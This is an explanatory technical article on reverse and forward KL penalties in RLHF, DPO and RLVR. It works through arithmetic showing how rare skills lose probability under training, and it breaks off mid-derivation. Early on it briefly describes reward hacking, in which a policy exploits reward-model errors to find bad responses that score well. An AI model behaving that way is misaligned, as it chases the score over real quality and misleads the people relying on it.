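# Reverse KL mode-seeking and the loss of low-probability skills in RLHF

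## What is the KL penalty, and what do reverse and forward mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x). RLHF moves the policy towards responses that people rate highly, while a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty keeps it near a frozen reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning began.

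RLHF usually has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The last step is reinforcement learning (RL). The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody labels answers during this step, so the reward model's errors directly affect the training.

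The contractors supplied only comparisons, and the reward model has to turn these into numbers. The standard way to do it is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

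The RL step then looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The developer picks a positive coefficient β to set the weight of the second term relative to the first. With a large β the policy hardly moves, and with β near zero only reward counts. In practice the training code subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of the amount subtracted is the penalty. Many implementations spread the penalty over the tokens of a response and apply the reward model's score only at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty.

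Early adopters used the KL penalty both to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and to preserve variety in its responses. A reward model is reliable only on responses resembling those it learned from, and a policy that moves far enough from them will find bad responses that score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone and warned that optimising the tone score without the penalty would produce incoherent text. They also described the penalty as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the distribution spread out. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, said more explicitly that the term deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". Subtracting the KL divergence rewards entropy because the divergence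 equals minus the entropy of π plus a term for how improbable π's responses are under the reference.

Three years later, in *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) blamed the same penalty for a loss of diversity. But Stiennon and colleagues compared the penalty with no penalty, while Wang and colleagues compared it with other penalties, so it could easily be better than nothing and worse than the alternatives. To see whether it is, we need to look at what the divergence measures.

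### Two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

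Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them 50 per cent. After training, the policy gives A 90 per cent and B 10 per cent. Averaging over the trained policy gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

and averaging over the reference gives

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

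Both lines use the same distributions and the same log ratios with opposite signs, but they weight the log ratios differently. Answer B, whose probability fell in training, has a weight of one tenth in the first line, because the trained policy now produces it a tenth of the time, and a weight of one half in the second.

The first quantity, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, which appears in the RLHF objective. The second, KL(π_ref‖π), is the forward KL. The names come from fitting an approximation to a target distribution, where forward KL averages over the target and reverse KL averages over the approximation. In the penalty, the reference is the target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes forward KL as penalising a policy for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, and reverse KL as discouraging responses that are unlikely under the reference.

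Reverse KL is easier to estimate during RL. Training already samples responses from the current policy, so the estimate needs only the reference model's probabilities for them. Estimating forward KL requires sampling responses from the reference model. Some researchers now track both. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising RL for language models, uses reverse KL as the training penalty and forward KL to check whether the policy still covers what the reference model could do.

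Reverse and forward KL are both f-divergences. These are defined using the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. A value of 1 means no change, and 0 means the probability has fallen to zero. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses drawn from the reference. Reverse KL fits this definition even though it averages over π, because weighting by u turns an average over π_ref into an average over π. Wang and colleagues list the functions below. The last column applies each to the example above, where u is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

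| Divergence | f(u) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.37 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.20 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | 0.42 (α = 0.5) |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.64 |

The α-divergence approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two, and the function in the table gives twice the value that most textbooks use. The column also shows that the divergences are on different scales. In this example, the same β gives a heavier penalty with chi-squared than with Jensen–Shannon, so an experiment that changes the divergence but keeps β fixed also changes the strength of the penalty.

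### The picture with two peaks

Most explanations of reverse and forward KL use the same illustration, which *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) gives in general form. For example, the target might have two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The goal is to find the single Gaussian closest to it.

Forward KL averages over the target. Half of the target lies under each peak, so a fit that leaves one peak uncovered has a very large divergence. The best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target, which puts its centre at 0 and its standard deviation at about 3.2. It covers both peaks, but it is densest in the middle, where the target has almost nothing. Reverse KL averages over the fit, so placing probability in the empty middle raises the divergence sharply. Missing a peak adds almost nothing, because the fit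 rarely produces points there. The best Gaussian therefore sits on one of the peaks, with a divergence of 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the best one that straddles both. This is why forward KL is called mass-covering (or mode-covering) and reverse KL is called mode-seeking. A mode here is a peak. For a language model, it is a group of similar responses with its own share of the probability, such as one method of solving a problem.

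Even here, reverse KL does not always favor a single peak. If the peaks move in to −2 and +2, the Gaussian that straddles both has the lower reverse KL too, at about 0.23 against roughly 0.6 for one that sits on a single peak. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) ran a fit of this kind in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* and found that reverse KL spread the Gaussian over both components. They treated this as a defect because they wanted more mode-seeking to improve performance.

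The illustration also depends on the fit being a single Gaussian. A single Gaussian cannot match both peaks of the target, so minimizing forward and reverse KL gives different compromises. If the fit were a mixture of two Gaussians, both divergences would reach zero when it matched the target. It therefore matters whether a large language model is more like the single Gaussian or the mixture. Lambert observes that the usual intuition assumes a policy with one mode, while pretrained language models have many. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that in RL the choice of penalty also changes the target.

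### Preference pairs, checked answers and rare skills

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same reverse-KL objective without RL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective's exact solution, a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels and the scaled log ratio can replace the reward model. Training becomes a classification problem on a fixed set of preference pairs, where the loss favours raising π/π_ref for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The reverse KL enters the loss through the logarithm, which Wang and colleagues replace with other functions to get other divergences.

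The reward need not come from people either. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution. The reward is often 1 or 0, as in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR whose objective keeps the reverse-KL penalty. The first reason for the penalty is much weaker here, since there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but the worry about variety still applies.

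Researchers usually measure that variety indirectly with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) uses pass@1 for single-attempt accuracy and pass@k for performance over several attempts. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63 per cent. If p falls to 0.01 per cent, that chance drops to 1 per cent, but pass@1 on the problem falls by less than one percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in most evaluations.

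A rare behaviour is a group of responses, or mode, to which the reference policy gives a small total probability ε, so it is seldom sampled. Rarity is defined for a group because any particular response of a few hundred words has a minute probability. A rare skill is a rare behaviour that is also useful. Usefulness is separate from frequency. Rafailov and colleagues mention high-quality code, which may be rare in the training data but which a developer wants more of. They also mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which a developer would not want a model to assert in half of its answers.

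Rarity in this sense also depends on the prompt. If one question in a million is in Welsh and a model always answers Welsh questions well, the skill is seldom needed but not rare, because it has high probability given a Welsh prompt. An unusual construction that the reference policy tries once in every five hundred attempts at a geometry problem is rare, even if geometry problems are common.

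## What does the penalty charge for dropping a rare behaviour?

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with some rare behaviour 1 per cent of the time, and after training the policy never does, while all other responses grow in proportion. Each of those responses is then 1/0.99 times as likely as before, so the reverse KL is 0.01005 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.001 units of reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.001 between two responses means that people would choose the better one 50.025 per cent of the time.

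The calculation is short. Write ε for the behaviour's probability under the reference. Reverse KL averages log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the trained policy, which no longer produces the dropped ones, so they contribute nothing. Every surviving response has π/π_ref = 1/(1 − ε), and the average is therefore

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log [1/(1 − ε)] = −log(1 − ε) ≈ ε

This is the smallest possible penalty for dropping a behaviour completely, because redistributing the freed probability in any other way gives a larger penalty. These values, like the others below, follow from the definitions by arithmetic, not from experiments.

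When a policy drops a rare behaviour, the whole penalty comes from the responses that remain. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) explains mode-seeking by noting that a response's own term in the sum, π·log(π/π_ref), goes to zero as π does, even when the reference gives the response a positive probability. That is correct, but dropping the response still incurs a penalty, because the other responses absorb the lost probability and each adds a little to the sum as it grows.

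Dropping several rare behaviours together incurs a slightly larger penalty than the sum of the penalties for dropping each one alone. A hundred behaviours at 0.1 per cent each make up a tenth of the reference distribution, and losing all of them gives a KL divergence of −log(0.9), or 0.105 nats. The divergence is 0.69 nats for a policy that drops half of the reference's probability mass and 4.6 nats for one that keeps only a hundredth of it. At β = 0.1, those last two divergences give penalties of 0.07 and 0.46 units of reward. The penalty is therefore small even for quite drastic narrowing, provided that the policy narrows onto behaviours the reference already produced.

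### A partial drop

Training rarely takes a probability all the way to zero. If the behaviour falls from ε to a smaller probability δ and the rest grows in proportion, the two KLs are

reverse: δ·log(δ/ε) + (1 − δ)·log[(1 − δ)/(1 − ε)]

forward: ε·log(ε/δ) + (1 − ε)·log[(1 − ε)/(1 − δ)]

For a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent, they give these charges in nats:

| Probability after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
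|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00155 | 0.00194 |
| 0.1% | 0.00674 | 0.01407 |
| 0.01% | 0.00949 | 0.03620 |
| One in a million | 0.01004 | 0.08215 |
| Zero | 0.01005 | infinite |

The two penalties hardly differ when the behaviour's probability halves, but they diverge as it becomes very rare. Reverse KL levels off near ε, while forward KL adds about 0.023 nats for every further tenfold fall. At 0.01 per cent, where a hundred attempts will seldom produce the skill, the reverse-KL penalty is already 94 per cent of what it would be if the skill were lost entirely, so the remaining fall adds almost nothing.

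Forward KL has no such upper limit. Lambert describes it as closer to the objective of distillation or behavioural cloning, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. An imitator that gives zero probability to something in its training data has an infinite loss. This protects rare behaviours less than it might seem to, because a language model almost never assigns exactly zero. If it gives the behaviour a probability of one in a million, the forward KL penalty is only 0.082 nats, or 0.008 units of reward at β = 0.1.

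### The price under other divergences

The same argument works for any f-divergence. The dropped responses have a ratio u = 0 and total weight ε under the reference. The others have u = 1/(1 − ε) and weight 1 − ε. The divergence is therefore

ε·f(0) + (1 − ε)·f(1/(1 − ε))

When ε is small, 1/(1 − ε) is about 1 + ε. Since f(1) = 0, the second part is about ε·f′(1), where f′ is the slope of f, and the price is approximately

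ε · [f(0) + f′(1)]

Here f(0) means the limit of f(u) as u falls to zero, which may be infinite. The formula includes f′(1) because different functions can define the same divergence. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) proves that subtracting f′(1)·(u − 1) from f leaves the divergence unchanged. The subtraction makes the slope at 1 zero and adds f′(1) to f(0), so the sum f(0) + f′(1) doesn't change. *AdaGAN* (2017), a paper on image generators, lists functions already adjusted this way. Its version for reverse KL is u log u − u + 1. Because the slope of this function at 1 is zero, the sum is just its value at u = 0, which is 1.

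The third column below shows the result of putting the functions from f-DPO, Wang and colleagues' version of DPO, into the formula. The last column rescales each divergence, which matters most for Jensen–Shannon.

| Divergence | f(0) and f′(1) | Price as f-DPO scales it | Price on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 and 0 | ε | 0.5ε |
| Reverse KL | 0 and 1 | ε | ε |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 and 0 | 0.69ε | 1.39ε |
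| α-divergence | 1/(1 − α) and 0 | ε/(1 − α) | ε/(1 − α) |
| Forward KL | infinite and −1 | infinite | infinite |

At the same β, Wang and colleagues' version of Jensen–Shannon penalises dropping a rare behaviour about 30 per cent less than reverse KL does, although Jensen–Shannon has a reputation for covering more of the target. They propose it as one of the penalties that could restore variety. An α-divergence with α = 0.5 penalises the loss twice as much as reverse KL, and one with α = 0.9 ten times as much.

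Part of this result comes from the differences in scale noted earlier. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) shows that all f-divergences agree on nearby distributions up to a constant factor, the second derivative of f at 1. That factor is 1 for both KLs and for the α-divergences, ½ for Jensen–Shannon as f-DPO writes it, and 2 for chi-squared. At equal β, f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon penalty is therefore also half as strong as reverse KL against ordinary small changes. If a developer doubles β to compensate, the penalty for dropping a rare behaviour becomes 1.39ε, which is more than under reverse KL. The right comparison depends on how the experiment sets β. Wang and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for every divergence when they trained f-DPO models on film reviews, so the penalty there is 0.69ε.

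On either scale, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is finite and proportional to ε, and research on image generators groups it with reverse KL for this reason. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) classifies divergences by how they treat very large mismatches. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon both have a tail weight of 1 where the model's probability falls far below the data's, while forward KL has a weight of 2. *Mode-Seeking Divergences* (Li and Farnia, 2023) explicitly calls Jensen–Shannon mode-seeking. *On Convergence in Wasserstein Distance and f-divergence Minimization Problems* (Li, Zhang and Farnia, 2024) shows that minimising it can end in a local optimum that misses some modes.

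The practical benefit of an infinite penalty is less clear. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) trained fast image generators to match a slower one under several divergences and measured recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real images a generator reproduces. On a standard set of small images, forward KL, whose penalty is infinite, scored 0.62, the same as Jensen–Shannon, whose penalty is finite. Reverse KL scored 0.60. The training used no reward and included a second, adversarial loss, so the result applies only loosely to RLHF.

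The name of a divergence can also mislead, because "chi-squared" can refer to either of two divergences that take their arguments in opposite orders. The f-DPO version, which is the one in the table, divides by the reference's probability, so the penalty for a drop is about ε, no larger than reverse KL's. *Uni-Instruct* (2025), another paper on image generation, counts chi-squared among the mode-covering divergences. Its version divides by the fitted model's probability, which makes the penalty for a complete drop infinite.

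### Adding costs more than removing

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of error in generated text. A model makes a type I error when it generates text that the real data lack, and a type II error when it fails to cover what the real data contain. Dropping a rare behaviour is a type II error relative to the reference policy, but reverse KL mainly penalises type I errors.

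If the earlier example runs in the opposite direction, the reference produces a behaviour once in a million attempts and training raises it to 1 per cent. Reverse KL is now 0.082 nats and forward KL is 0.010, the same two figures as before but swapped. Under reverse KL, the penalty for adding the behaviour is about eight times the penalty for removing it. The rarer the behaviour was in the reference, the wider this gap becomes, and if the reference gave it no probability, the penalty for adding it is infinite.

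In general, adding a small probability δ where the reference has none raises the penalty by about δ·(M − f′(1)), where M is the limit of f's slope as u grows. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) calls M the maximal slope. M is infinite for reverse KL and for f-DPO's chi-squared. The increase is δ for forward KL and 0.69δ for Jensen–Shannon, which penalises a removal by the same amount. For an α-divergence it is δ/α, so a higher α increases the penalty for dropping behaviour and reduces the penalty for adding it.

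*CARE-RFT* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, argues that reverse KL's unbounded penalty keeps a policy away from tokens that were unlikely under the reference model, where new reasoning strategies might be found. In its experiments, training without the penalty improved scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than training with it, although the penalty helped preserve calibration and factual accuracy. "Unbounded" somewhat overstates the obstacle, since the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability rises. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty cancels the reward once training has made the response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference. A behaviour that starts at one in a thousand therefore has a lot of room to become more common, while one that starts at one in a billion has much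 less.

The asymmetry could also make a lost behaviour hard to recover. While the original reference stays in place, a policy that has dropped a behaviour lowers its penalty by bringing it back. If the developer uses the trained policy as the reference for another round of RL, bringing the behaviour back raises the penalty instead. For a behaviour that fell from 1 per cent to one in a million in the first round, the penalty for losing it was 0.010 nats, and the penalty for restoring it to 1 per cent in the second is 0.082 nats.

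### A low price is not a motive

The penalty doesn't explain why a policy would drop a behaviour. It is lowest when the policy equals the reference, so dropping any behaviour from the reference raises it, even if only slightly. If all responses earned the same reward, the best policy would be the reference, including its rare behaviours.

Only the reward can favour dropping a rare behaviour. Suppose the behaviour has probability ε and earns g less on average than the other responses. Dropping it raises the average reward by ε·g and the KL penalty by about β·ε. Rarity shrinks both in proportion, so ε cancels, and dropping the behaviour completely beats leaving the policy unchanged whenever g exceeds roughly β. At β = 0.1, the required reward gap is 0.1, which corresponds to people preferring the other responses 52.5 per cent of the time. For a behaviour that makes up half of the reference's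 responses, the required gap is 0.14, so rarity lowers the threshold by less than a third.

This comparison considers only two options, keeping the behaviour or dropping it completely. A policy that exactly maximised the objective would make the behaviour rarer without eliminating it. With forward KL, no finite reward gap would be enough to favour dropping it completely, while with f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon divergence at the same β, a gap of 0.07 would be enough.

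A rare skill that the reward model scores fairly should have no such gap, and may well receive a higher reward than the alternatives. Reverse KL and the reward then both favour keeping it, but their combined effect is weak. A skill with a probability of 1 per cent and a reward 0.5 higher than the alternatives contributes 0.005 to the average reward, and the penalty for losing it adds 0.001. Training has to detect a difference of that size from a limited number of samples, few of which will show the skill.

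## Does the optimal policy keep rare behaviours?

A policy that solved the RLHF objective perfectly could still produce everything the reference policy can. Some of it, though, might come up so seldom that no user would ever see it. How seldom depends on the reward and on β, through a formula for the target distribution, the policy that maximises the objective when nothing limits the training:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

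The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation of DPO starts from the same formula.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. When this replaces the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

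E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise the objective is to lower KL(π‖π*), which reaches zero when π equals π*. Maximising reward under a reverse-KL penalty is therefore equivalent to fitting the policy to π* by reverse KL. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for any β.

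The title of the 2022 paper refers to reading the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior belief about what text to produce, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief. In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the target is then what a developer would get by sampling from the reference and keeping each text with that probability. This filter removes offensive text and keeps inoffensive text, regardless of how rare either is.

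### Two reverse KLs in one objective

The equation above contains two divergences. People often confuse them, but Korbak and colleagues point out that they are different. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty, which the developer writes into the objective and can track during training. KL(π‖π*) is the remaining distance between the policy and the target. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response.

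Let the reference produce some behaviour 1 per cent of the time, let β be 0.1, and let every response that shows the behaviour earn 0.2 less than the others. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people then prefer the others 55 per cent of the time. The target multiplies the behaviour's weight by exp(−2), or 0.135, so its share becomes

0.01 · 0.135 / (0.01 · 0.135 + 0.99) = 0.14%

Here are both divergences, in nats, for three possible policies:

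| Policy | Share of the behaviour | KL to the reference | KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 1% | 0 | 0.0113 |
| Target | 0.14% | 0.0060 | 0 |
| Behaviour dropped completely | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0014 |

Training starts in the first row and should end in the second, with the penalty rising and the divergence from the target π* (last column) falling. The penalty only pulls the policy back towards the reference, so any mode-seeking has to come from the divergence from π*. In the picture with two peaks, the approximation settles on one peak of the distribution it is fitted to, which in RLHF is π*.

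The last column also shows how weakly the objective protects what the target keeps. A policy that has lost the behaviour completely is only 0.0014 nats from the target, which at β = 0.1 amounts to 0.00014 units of reward. The penalty for dropping the behaviour is again −β·log(1 − p), but p is now the behaviour's share under the target. The target may therefore make a rare behaviour rarer than it was, and a policy that then loses the rest incurs almost no penalty.

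Korbak and colleagues distinguish these two failures in general terms. A developer can choose a bad target, or choose a good one and fail to approximate it. The formula for π* concerns only the first failure.

### How much survives

The optimal policy never gives zero probability to anything the reference can produce, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this formally for a reference that gives every option some probability, and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. That conclusion follows only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. The next table applies the formula to a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent, for several reward gaps against it and three values of β.

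| Reward gap | People who prefer the others | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 5 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.82% | 0.14% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61% | 0.007% | about 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1 | 73% | 0.37% | 5 in 10 million | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

With a gap of 0.2 at β = 0.1, the policy has a 13 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 63 per cent for the reference. With a gap of 1 at the same β, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. The behaviour still has a positive probability, as the formal result requires, but an ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss it.

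Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. If the developer takes the optimal policy as the new reference and trains again with the same reward and β, the factor exp(r/β) applies twice, which is equivalent to training once with half the β. In the example with a gap of 0.2, three rounds of training reduce the share from 1 per cent to 0.14 per cent, then 0.018 per cent, then 0.0025 per cent.

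The exponential increases the probability of a rare skill just as strongly when the reward favours it. If responses that show the skill earn 0.5 more than the others, the target at β = 0.1 raises their share from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. So whether the optimal policy keeps a rare skill depends mostly on the sign of a reward difference that may be small.

### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues build their theory on this target. They first tested the usual intuition about the two KLs on approximating distributions of different flexibility. A single Gaussian behaved as in the picture with two peaks. A categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for every outcome, came close to the whole target whichever KL they minimised. They expect large pretrained models to behave more like the categorical distribution. If so, a policy trained well enough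 will match its target, and whether it keeps rare behaviours depends on the target's shape.

They call a target multimodal, informally, if all high-reward responses have high probability. To find out when that holds, they compare two responses under π*. Z cancels in the ratio, which leaves

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

When two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative probability stays what it was under the reference. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it is 15 times as likely in the target for any value of β, so lowering β doesn't make the rarer response more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues find the same for a forward-KL penalty, although its target has a different form.

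When the reference gives two responses the same probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other under the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues take a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward response is then about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

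If the rarer response also earns more, the two effects oppose each other, and they cancel when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference. The other had a reward of 1 but was roughly a seventh as likely, with a log probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the two should be equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy gave more probability to the more common peak at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10. For a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent, the condition requires a reward lead of 0.46 at β = 0.1 and of 0.0046 at β = 0.001. At a low β, a rare skill can therefore take over if its reward is slightly higher, but a slight error in the reward model can also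 wipe it out.

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". When the KL penalty is weak and rewards vary, the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. If rewards are equal, it reproduces any imbalance in the reference model. Better optimisation won't restore variety in either case, because the policy already matches the target. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards to give the objective a different target.

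The formula supports this conclusion for weak penalties, but when rewards are equal, the target keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy gives one correct method 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, the target does too. Neither distribution is multimodal under the paper's definition, but the objective has only preserved an imbalance that already existed. This is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about losing rare skills.

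In RLVR the result is more reassuring still, because the optimal policy moves probability from incorrect answers to correct ones. Suppose the reference uses a common method 99 per cent of the time and a rare one 1 per cent of the time, and that the common method succeeds in 50 per cent of its attempts and the rare one in 5 per cent. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Under the optimal policy, the rare method's total share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because nearly all of its failures disappear. But its correct answers rise from 0.05 per cent of all responses to 0.1 per cent, so the optimal policy solves problems by the rare method about twice as often as the reference did. A calculation from average rewards would miss this increase. The average gap between the methods is 0.45, and if every response had that gap, the rare method's share would fall to about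 0.01 per cent. The formula applies to individual responses, so how much probability a behaviour keeps depends on how its rewards vary as well as on their average.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the target doesn't fully explain the loss of rare behaviours. They trained a language model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the one the starting model already favoured. The target would have kept both answers in their original proportion. Unless the starting model almost never gave the less favoured answer, the training must have removed it for some other reason.

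The comparison with the categorical distribution has limits too. A categorical distribution over 100 outcomes can adjust each outcome's probability separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for a vast number of possible responses, so making one response less likely changes the probabilities of many others. Korbak and colleagues note that a given model may be unable to represent the target distribution π*. Some distance to π* then always remains, and because reverse KL measures that distance, the mode-seeking explanation becomes relevant again. The ICLR version of the theory leaves room for this. In the revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) state that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

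### Whether to blame the penalty

Korbak and colleagues used the same formula to explain why the KL penalty maintains a model's fluency and diversity. They observe that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the highest-reward response, or divides it among several that tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. They regard this as a flaw in plain reward maximisation, because a developer who knew the single best answer to a prompt would still not want the model to give only that answer.

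*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also blames maximising average reward for the pressure to collapse. According to the paper, the KL term "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning.

These claims are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' mathematics. As β grows, the target approaches the reference and keeps all its variety. As β shrinks, the target approaches the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The title's claim that regularised RL is "designed to mode collapse" therefore fits small β, and the description of the penalty as a safeguard fits large β. At β = 0.001, with rewards that differ by tenths, the penalty has practically no effect. At β = 0.1, with rewards that differ by a few hundredths, it preserves most of a rare behaviour's original probability. Raising β preserves more of it but reduces the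 gain in reward.

### Why people might score rare behaviour lower

The target makes a rare behaviour rarer only if the reward counts against it, and it isn't obvious why the reward should. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who compare responses favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people come to like what they encounter often and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

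One study measured the bias toward predictable text using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each response. It compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more helpful response in each pair tended to be more predictable, meaning it had a higher average log probability per token under a base model (one with no preference training). An extra nat per token corresponded to an extra 0.57 units of reward when the base model was Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when it was GLM 4.5. When the study used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

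A response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being the more helpful of the two. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 42 per cent higher odds correspond to a reward gap of 0.35. If a rare behaviour is just as good as the usual responses but one standard deviation less predictable, the target at β = 0.1 reduces its probability from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

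*Verbalized Sampling* goes further and writes the reward as the true quality of a response plus α·log π_ref(y|x), where α is the strength of the bias. With this reward the target becomes

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

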